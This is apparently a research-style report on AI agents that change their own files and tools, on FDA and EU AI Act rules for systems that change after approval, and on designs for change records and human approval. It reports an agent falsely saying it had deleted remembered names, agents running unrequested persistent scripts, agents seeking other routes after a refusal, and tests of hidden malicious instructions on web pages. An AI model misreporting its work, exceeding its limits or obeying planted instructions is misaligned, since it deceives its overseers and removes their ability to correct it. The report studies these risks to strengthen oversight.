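A later report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 mostly newer models. In the customer-service cases, ten models gave unsafe responses 90% to 100% of the time once they had the misleading records, up from 10% or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested, so the problem isn't inevitable. In the tool test, the models failed 24% to 56% of the time. The report gives a failure rate of zero for agents that had not built tools, but it counts only failures that involve a reused tool, so their rate could only be zero. Those agents might have made the same mistakes with freshly written code.

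The same report also tested OpenClaw itself, with a more reassuring result. For 48 hours, agents read and posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their personality and limits. The researchers then took one file that an agent had rewritten and gave it to four models, to see whether they would follow hidden malicious instructions on 30 test web pages:

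| Model | Followed the instructions with the original file | With the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

None of the models got worse, and two improved by more than one page. The researchers attribute this to the many posts about security on Moltbook at the time, whose advice the agent adopted. Agents that read something else might change in another direction. The table also covers only one rewritten file, which three of the four models had not written. Agents whose original file put security first mostly left it unchanged, which suggests that owners can limit self-change to some extent through an agent's initial instructions.

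None of these experiments included an owner supervising the agent. They show that an agent's behaviour can change in ways an owner would want to know about, but not whether owners notice.

### Plain files and the people who read them

OpenClaw's text files are far easier to inspect than the inside of a language model. In the invoice example, an owner who opened the new skill would find the line about sending small reminders without approval and could delete it.

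Other changes don't appear in the files an owner would think to open. Ash's two endless scripts ran on the server. When a researcher told Ash to forget some people's names, it removed them from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the conversation it was working from. In another test, Ash's memory file linked to an online set of rules that someone other than its owner could edit, so the rules could change while the link stayed the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that OpenClaw agents stored what they had learned in six forms, including logs and program code, which makes them harder to monitor than agents with a single memory.

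A person reading a long instruction file may also see rules that the model never receives, because OpenClaw by default shortens any instruction file longer than 20,000 characters.

A harmful change can look harmless even when it is complete and readable. Shao and colleagues let a program reorganise the steps of a coding agent to improve its test scores. The reorganised agent made three independent attempts, then combined them into a final answer. Few reviewers would have objected to asking for three attempts, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last step favoured the most detailed attempt, even when the detail made it more dangerous.

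The unofficial guide advises owners to look through their agent's saved skills "now and then", especially if the agent handles email, money or the command line. Neither the guide nor OpenClaw's documentation gives figures on how often owners do this. Many probably don't, since most users made little use of Jelly's Schema View or Claude Code's reasoning summaries. OpenClaw counts how often each skill is used so that it can archive idle ones, but its documentation doesn't describe a count of how often owners read them.

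## Rules for systems that change after approval: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

OpenClaw's owners can decide whether to review what their agent has changed, but in the United States the maker of an AI monitor for intensive care generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the manufacturer later retrains the model, hospitals may rely on a version that no regulator has examined.

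Traditionally, a manufacturer has to submit a new application for each significant change. This keeps the approval accurate, but patients have to wait for another review before they benefit from an improvement such as fewer false alarms. The US and the EU also let the manufacturer describe a change in advance, so that the original approval covers it.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

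In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025, and its summary lists the same three parts as the 2024 edition. The new edition also includes a flowchart and example scenarios, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

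The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on performance. It also covers how often changes will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the description include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It also sets the criteria for passing the tests in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

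The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. But if a manufacturer departed from a plan the FDA had authorised, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

### A monitor that learns to raise fewer false alarms

One of the guidance's hypothetical devices reads an intensive care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes the device detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

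The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of less than two percentage points. The retrained model detects 89.5% in a test of 2,500 episodes, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 88.3% to 90.7%. Treating the original 90% as exact, the manufacturer can be fairly sure that the retrained model detects more than 88% of episodes, and can release the update if false alarms have also fallen significantly. With only 500 episodes, the same 89.5% would fail because the interval would run from about 86.8% to 92.2%, which extends below 88%. The manufacturer would then have to record the failure and keep the old model.

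The comparison with the original device matters when there are several updates. If the plan compared each update only with the previous one, five updates that each lost 1.5 percentage points could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 82.5%.

In the guidance's second scenario, sensitivity and false alarms stay the same after retraining, but the model can now predict a patient's instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses, but must submit a new application because the plan doesn't mention the ability or include a test for it. Nobody planned this ability, as is true of some tools that agents write, but the manufacturer found it during testing, before a nurse had to interpret an alarm about a patient who still seemed well.

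Two more examples in the guidance show how narrow a plan can be. One manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Another retrains software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it can detect collapsed lungs equally well. Both need a new application, the first because the test changed and the second because the plan did not include the new function.

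An update can pass the agreed tests without preserving what staff have learned. In every 1,000 episodes, the retrained monitor could miss 60 that the old one caught and catch 55 that the old one missed. Its sensitivity would still be 89.5%, but its compatibility score, as Bansal and colleagues define it, would be 840/900, or about 0.93. The guidance suggests testing high-risk groups of patients separately. It also suggests that manufacturers consider whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. This would help staff find the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, but the guidance doesn't require it.

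At least one device, Fibresolve, has received a diagnostic update under its authorised plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer had to compare the new version with the old one in subgroups of patients.

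### What users are told

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, tell users that the device has a plan for updates and that these may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how the manufacturer made the change and how well the device now performs. It should also explain how users will hear about changes, for example through a version history. It should not list changes not yet made, because users might think the device already has them.

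The guidance goes further, with questions for manufacturers about whether users will see the version number when they review the device's results, whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update or decline the update, and whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version. The statute is less detailed. It lets the FDA require labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

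Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. Manufacturers without a plan may leave their devices alone, make only minor changes or apply again, so the other 751 devices aren't necessarily changing without permission.

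About three-quarters of the 43 plans described how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70% listed changes to labelling or instructions, 33% listed notices in the device's own interface, and some listed both. A nurse who hears the alarm may never open the revised instructions, just as many Claude Code users probably never read its changelog. The nurse is more likely to see an interface notice, but only about ten of the 794 devices had a plan that listed one.

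More countries may soon adopt such plans. In August 2026, an international forum of medical device regulators finalised principles for adopting them, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers far more than medicine. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that filters job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

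These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessment, which made compliance harder than expected. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the same dates.

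Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
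- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to act, but a stop button would hardly make oversight effective against an agent that can wipe a database in nine seconds. The article also doesn't specifically require providers to tell overseers about each update, though overseers could argue that they can't understand a system's limits if those limits change without their being told. Article 13 does require the instructions for use to include any changes that the provider determined in advance.

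### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this term, and its test amounts to:

Substantial modification = unplanned change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

"Unplanned" means the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. "Compliance" means meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. "Intended purpose" means the use for which the provider assessed the system.

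Article 43(4) also has a rule for systems that keep learning after release. Under the 2024 text of the Act, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page says its text does not yet include the amendments.

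The Act's introductory recitals help explain its articles but do not override them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The recital seems to set a lower threshold than Article 3(23), which covers changes that actually affect compliance.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the test to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying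 language model with a newer one. Either could change who gets an interview. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

Much therefore depends on how broadly the provider wrote the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a planned change needs. For recruitment software and most other systems classified by their use, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so it could try to describe future changes loosely enough to avoid another one. Providers of medical devices in the EU have less room to do this because their devices often need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products. In the US, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it.

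The test also applies to only one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software from several vendors. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk, and System C uses that estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm on the ward after surgery. A's provider releases a planned update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. If the update moves a patient from high to low risk, C will wait for a larger change in the patient's vital signs before it alerts anyone. C's provider has changed nothing, and A's planned update probably isn't a substantial modification, but the nurses' mental model of C is now out of date.

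### An agent that writes a tool during a night shift

Neither the FDA's examples nor the AI Act mentions an agent that writes its own tools, so applying the rules to one requires interpretation. Suppose an approved hospital agent uses patients' vital signs to warn staff when someone is getting worse. It can write and save small programs, and one night it writes a new one:

| What the new tool does | Could a plan have described it? | Probable result |
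|---|---|---|
| Converts readings from a new make of monitor into the usual format | Yes, with a list of acceptable monitors and a test | No new review if it passes |
| Adds nurses' written notes to the data behind the warnings | Perhaps, if the plan named the notes and had a test for them | New review if the plan did not cover it |
| Changes patients' drug doses | Not realistically, because the agent now has a different purpose | New review |

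For the first tool, the FDA's guidance lists new sources of the same kind of data among the changes a manufacturer could plan. The guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, and suggests setting limits on them. The manufacturer could write tests in advance, using readings whose correct conversions it knows, and the harness could block any new converter until it passed them. A person would then have designed the tests, even if nobody was awake to read the converter's code before it was used.

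The second tool is harder to test. To find out whether notes make the warnings more accurate, the manufacturer would need data from many patients rather than a few sample files. If the manufacturer had not foreseen the tool, it would have no test ready. The agent could write one, but it would then be testing a tool it had made itself. Under either regime, the safe course is to stop the agent from using the tool until the manufacturer has tested it and obtained any new approval.

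EU law also leaves unclear who would be responsible for the change. The Act can treat another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider, with a provider's duties. But here the agent wrote the tool on the hospital's computers, and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer chose it. Schnurr raises a similar problem with agents that come to do high-risk work nobody deployed them for, and suggests that the rules need further guidance. In the hospital example, the manufacturer seems the better party to hold responsible, because it gave the agent the ability to write tools and can limit that ability.

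The manufacturer might argue that nothing has changed, because writing programs is part of how the approved agent works. This argument is reasonable for a script that the agent uses once and deletes, but weaker for a saved tool that affects warnings about every later patient. If regulators accepted the argument for saved tools too, the original assessment would have to cover every tool the agent might write. That would be manageable only if the harness allowed the agent to do very little, such as read from named sources without ever changing a record.

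### Whether a changed screen counts

Neither regime treats every change to a screen as significant. For many devices, the FDA asks whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a new font would rarely matter but a less visible alarm might. In one FDA example, the manufacturer of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions wants to release a version for patients, which would tell them to see a dermatologist if a lesion looked suspicious. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application because the plan did not consider the risks of patients using the software themselves.

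In the EU, the strongest argument for treating a changed screen as a substantial modification comes from reading Articles 3(23) and 14 together. Suppose a recruitment agent used to list every CV it opened, and an update replaces the list with "Read 40 CVs", much as Claude Code replaced file names with counts. If recruiters used the list to notice when the agent skipped someone, the update may have made their oversight less effective. That could affect compliance with Article 14, and under Article 3(23) an unplanned change that affects compliance is a substantial modification. The provider could answer that the names are still available in another view. A regulator would then have to decide whether recruiters can still oversee the agent effectively.

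### Planned change and general agents

The main objection to both regimes is that planning changes in advance works better for a device with one job than for an agent with many. A heart monitor's manufacturer can define a correct alarm and test whether retraining makes the alarms more accurate. A general agent might book flights and compare job applicants, and no single test covers both. Schnurr argues that the EU's rule on substantial modification needs an assessed baseline, which general-purpose systems usually lack. The FDA's plans have similar limits. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model.

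One reply is that a company can use a general model to build and sell a product with a definite purpose, such as ranking CVs, and can then assess that product and plan its updates. This reply works less well when people use a general assistant to help with hiring. In one of Schnurr's examples, human resources staff rank applicants themselves but ask a chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this makes their employer the provider of a high-risk system. A low threshold for counting as a provider would impose a provider's duties on many employers that only bought a chatbot licence, but a high one would leave a tool that influences hiring without an assessment.

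Regulators could instead approve limits that the harness enforces, like the block on deleting mail described earlier. For a recruitment agent, one limit might be "never send a rejection without a person's approval". After each change, the provider would still have to test whether the agent summarised CVs fairly.

In ordinary use, most of the agents described so far would fall outside both sets of rules, because tidying a desktop or editing code is neither a medical use nor on the EU's high-risk list. Their makers can largely choose what to disclose about updates, as the Silent Updates scorecard found, and whether to follow design guidelines.

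## Proposals for making changes visible, approved and reversible

The law requires a change plan for some medical devices. Where it doesn't, designers decide how much users learn about a change and whether they can refuse or undo it. Researchers have been advising designers on these decisions since long before AI agents existed.

### Scrutable personalisation

Software that personalises itself keeps a user model, which is stored information about a person's interests, knowledge and goals. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, wants user models to be scrutable, meaning that people can inspect them, see where each entry came from and correct it. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) describes an imaginary reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories about films featuring Flipper, the dolphin. Jane should be able to find out that she had rated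 several such films highly and ordered others online. If she had ordered them for a nephew, she could then correct the entry.

Kay also thought people would want to know what a different user would see, and whether they were missing anything. To answer the second question, software has to display what it has left out.

Kay and Marek Czarkowski built a series of teaching websites that do this. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes the third, Tutor3. Before a course on the Unix operating system, a student answers questions about their goals and background, such as whether they want to learn the material or revise it. Each lesson then includes or omits passages according to simple rules about those answers.

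A link at the bottom of an adapted page, "How was this page adapted to you?", opens a list of the student's answers that affected it. Clicking "show me" beside an answer opens a copy of the lesson with the included text in green and the excluded text in red. A student who chose "revise" would see the word "revised" in green and "learnt" in red. The student can change the answer at any time, and the lesson changes with it.

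Few students used these features. In a field trial of the first version, 29% of the 113 registered students explored the adaptation, and 27% of those, about nine people, checked what the site had included and excluded. In tests of the second version, users could not scrutinise it effectively, so the researchers redesigned the explanations.

They then tested Tutor3 on five people, who played a fictional student called Fred and thought aloud as they worked. All five understood that Fred's answers controlled the content. Three needed help to find the link that explained how, one found it unaided, and a browser fault had already opened the explanation for the fifth. One participant changed an answer and compared the pages by eye, noticing the text that had been added but not the text that had been left out. Another never worked out how to get back to Fred's answers.

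Those five participants had a worksheet telling them to investigate the adaptation, whereas an ordinary student is trying to finish a lesson. Czarkowski, in *A scrutable adaptive hypertext*, therefore expected people to look at the adaptation only rarely, and concluded that the tools for doing so must be easy to find and usable without training. Czarkowski and Kay (2006), in *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity*, added that users expect software to adapt to them but don't expect to be able to control the adaptation.

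Tutor3 was also an easy case. Its user model contained only what students had typed in, with no inferences like the ones about Jane, and its rules were simple enough for it to highlight exactly what each answer did. An AI assistant can list what it has remembered about someone, but no comparable rule connects a remembered fact to a particular sentence in its reply.

### Microsoft's guidelines

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, set out 18 rules for designers of AI products. Most of the authors worked at Microsoft. Four of the rules deal directly with change:

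- **Update and adapt cautiously.** Limit disruptive changes to the system's behaviour. One music service replaced the song suggestions below the user's selection but kept the list above it constant, much as some menus keep commands in fixed positions.
- **Convey the consequences of user actions.** Tell people how what they do now will affect the system later, for example that hiding an advert will change which adverts they see.
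- **Provide global controls.** Let people set what the system monitors and how it behaves overall.
- **Notify users about changes.** Tell people when the system gains or updates a capability.

The researchers condensed 168 recommendations from companies, articles and academic papers to 20. Eleven team members tested these on 13 products and cut the list to 18. One of the recommendations they dropped was to be especially conservative at first. They thought it mattered when building a model but was hard to observe on a screen.

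Next, 49 design practitioners looked for examples of the rules in 20 popular products, including shopping sites, navigation apps and voice assistants. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a rule, 277 in which it broke one and 89 in between, and judged a rule irrelevant 106 times. Products often broke the rule on global controls. Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wordings of nine rules and preferred the new wording for eight.

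This is good evidence that designers can understand the rules and apply them to many products, but nobody tested whether users catch more errors when a product follows them. The inspections were also a poor test of the rule about cautious updating, since each was meant to take about an hour. One practitioner said the rule was hard to assess in a single session.

A product can follow the guideline on notifying users of changes and still leave them unaware, as happened when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. The guidelines also don't recommend a way to restore an earlier version of the system, although one recommends making individual mistakes easy to correct.

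### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Better notices help only if the person reading them is alert and knows the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents reduce both alertness and skill. Overseers have to follow a long stream of plans, tool calls and results while doing their own work. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they stop paying close attention to a system that is usually right, and their skill declines as they do less of the work.

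Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on those approvals could, without the developer intending it, favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

They ask for six kinds of support, the first three mainly from the developers who build agents and the rest from the organisations that deploy them:

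| Support | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents the related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors test whether the reviewer is still paying attention |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
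| Role design | Nobody who benefits from an output is the one to approve it |

The evidence for the decline is uneven. Much of it concerns people who use AI, for example to write essays, rather than people who oversee it. The feedback loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and an employer could use the data to judge performance.

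They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't rule out people getting better at it. The argument also doesn't depend on the interface changing, so a record of changes would do little about the decline it describes.

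### A change record for a mail-reading tool

The following example is invented. An office manager at a building firm supervises an agent that matches suppliers' emailed invoices to the firm's orders. The agent works by clicking through the mailbox, and the manager looks over now and then to check that it has opened the right email. The agent has now written a tool that fetches emails as data, like the one in the Agent S4 experiments, and wants to use it. Before deciding, the manager sees this record:

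| | Version 12 of the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| What changed | The agent fetches emails with a new tool. Version 11 opened them on the screen. |
| Who made the change | The agent wrote the tool on 3 March. No engineer has read the code. |
| Why (the agent's explanation) | Clicking is slow and sometimes opens the wrong email. |
| Permissions | No new ones. The tool can read every folder in seconds. The harness blocks it from sending, moving or deleting mail. |
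| What you will no longer see | Emails opening one at a time. A log will list the sender, subject and time of each email the agent reads. |
| Test results | On 50 old invoices, version 11 matched 45 correctly and version 12 matched 47. Version 12 got two wrong that version 11 had got right. Both were scanned images. No email was altered. |
| How to go back | Choose "Return to version 11". Invoices already matched will stay as they are until someone corrects them. |

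The entry on permissions would mislead the manager if it stopped after "No new ones", because the tool makes an existing permission much more powerful. Version 11 could also open any folder, but reading them all would have taken hours, and the manager would probably have noticed.

The test results list the two new errors because a manager who had stopped checking scanned invoices now has to start checking them again. Version 12's compatibility with version 11 is 43/45, or about 0.96.

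The agent shouldn't fill in most of the record, since AI tools often describe features they haven't fully built. The harness can list the permissions, and a separate test program can report the results. Only the reason for the change has to come from the agent, and the record labels it as the agent's explanation. Going back to version 11 wouldn't recall a payment the firm had already made on a wrong match.

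### Approval or notice

If every change needed a decision, the manager would soon stop reading the records. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to limit how many of an agent's actions need approval. The harness sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts could also show whether an action can be undone.

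Those two criteria work for single actions but miss something about the mail-reading tool. It does little damage and the manager can easily remove it, yet it takes away the view that the manager relied on to catch mistakes. A change to an agent's tools therefore needs a further test, which is whether the supervisor loses a way of checking the work. Applied to the invoice agent, the three tests give these answers:

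| Proposed change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start using the mail-reading tool | Approval | The manager loses the view of each email |
| Make the tool faster, with the same log and test results | Notice | The manager loses nothing and can reverse it |
| Let the tool read a second mailbox | Approval | The agent gains access to new information |
| Let the tool mark emails as read | Approval | A colleague may overlook an email marked as read |
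| Shorten the log to "Read 40 emails" | Approval | The manager loses the replacement view |
| Return to version 11 after a fault | Notice | Waiting for approval would prolong the fault |
| Change which changes need approval | Approval | The agent could otherwise exempt itself |

If the manager doesn't respond, the agent should stay on version 11. Notices can go in a weekly list, with an option to reverse each item.

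A refusal also has to be enforced. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. If the manager rejected the tool, the agent might write a temporary script that does the same job. The harness would have to block the agent from fetching mail as data by any method, not just through that tool.

### When people stop reading

The main objection to these proposals is that notices and approvals use up attention, and people who see too many stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The evidence for this problem is strong enough that anyone proposing another approval step has to address it.

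The largest study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check) reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands:

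| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although people who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Testers may also have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Anthropic published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the 13.6% block rate would need a very large upward correction to be acceptable.

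In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone proves little. More tellingly, 62% of users have avoided prompts by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

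User review sometimes fails because the approval prompt gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever that file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on one line, is also among the least informative.

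People seem to engage more when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, and they may also read change records, which are more like plans than commands. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste or missing requirements, though, so the figure doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous plan.

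An automated check could take over many of the routine decisions, as Anthropic proposes. But a classifier that looks for destructive commands is unlikely to flag a tool that deletes nothing but hides the emails the manager used to check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated check they can't inspect. Software should screen individual actions, and supervisors should review only the few changes that affect how they supervise.

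The firm could test whether the manager reads even those few records by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The harness could occasionally send the manager a false record of a tool that deletes emails after reading them. If the manager approves it, no emails are deleted, but the firm learns that its approval step isn't working.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Attention also depends on whether people think their work makes a difference. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. The tutors read anonymised conversations afterwards and commented in writing on how the assistant should have behaved.

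By the sixth week, the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. One described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Valued by most tutors for the control it gave them |
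| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback on the tutors' own comments | Useful, but they wanted it more often |
| Saving a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Little sense of connection, because students couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant, based on the tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors still doubted their impact |

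The questionnaire results were also mixed. Between the two workshops, ratings of mastery (the tutors' sense of understanding the job and doing it well) rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But all except one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before, despite their comments about the sharing page. These ratings are weak evidence, because there were only eight tutors and no comparison group, and exams were approaching. Faas and colleagues studied the quality of the work and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it is unknown whether any of the six changes improved that kind of oversight.

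The last change in the table is the most relevant to change records. The researchers turned the tutors' comments into new instructions for the assistant, telling it to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints. The tutors wanted these revisions to happen continuously so they could see what their comments achieved. A change record could help by including the correction that prompted a change, such as "You told the agent on 2 March that it had confused two suppliers." Supervisors may be more willing to read a notice about a change that resulted from their own feedback.

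The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show people where their judgements differ but can't supply the standard, which somebody in charge has to choose. The invoice agent's test results avoid this difficulty because an invoice either matches an order or doesn't. If the agent also answered suppliers' complaints, the firm would have to decide what counted as a good answer before the manager could learn anything from a score of 47 out of 50.
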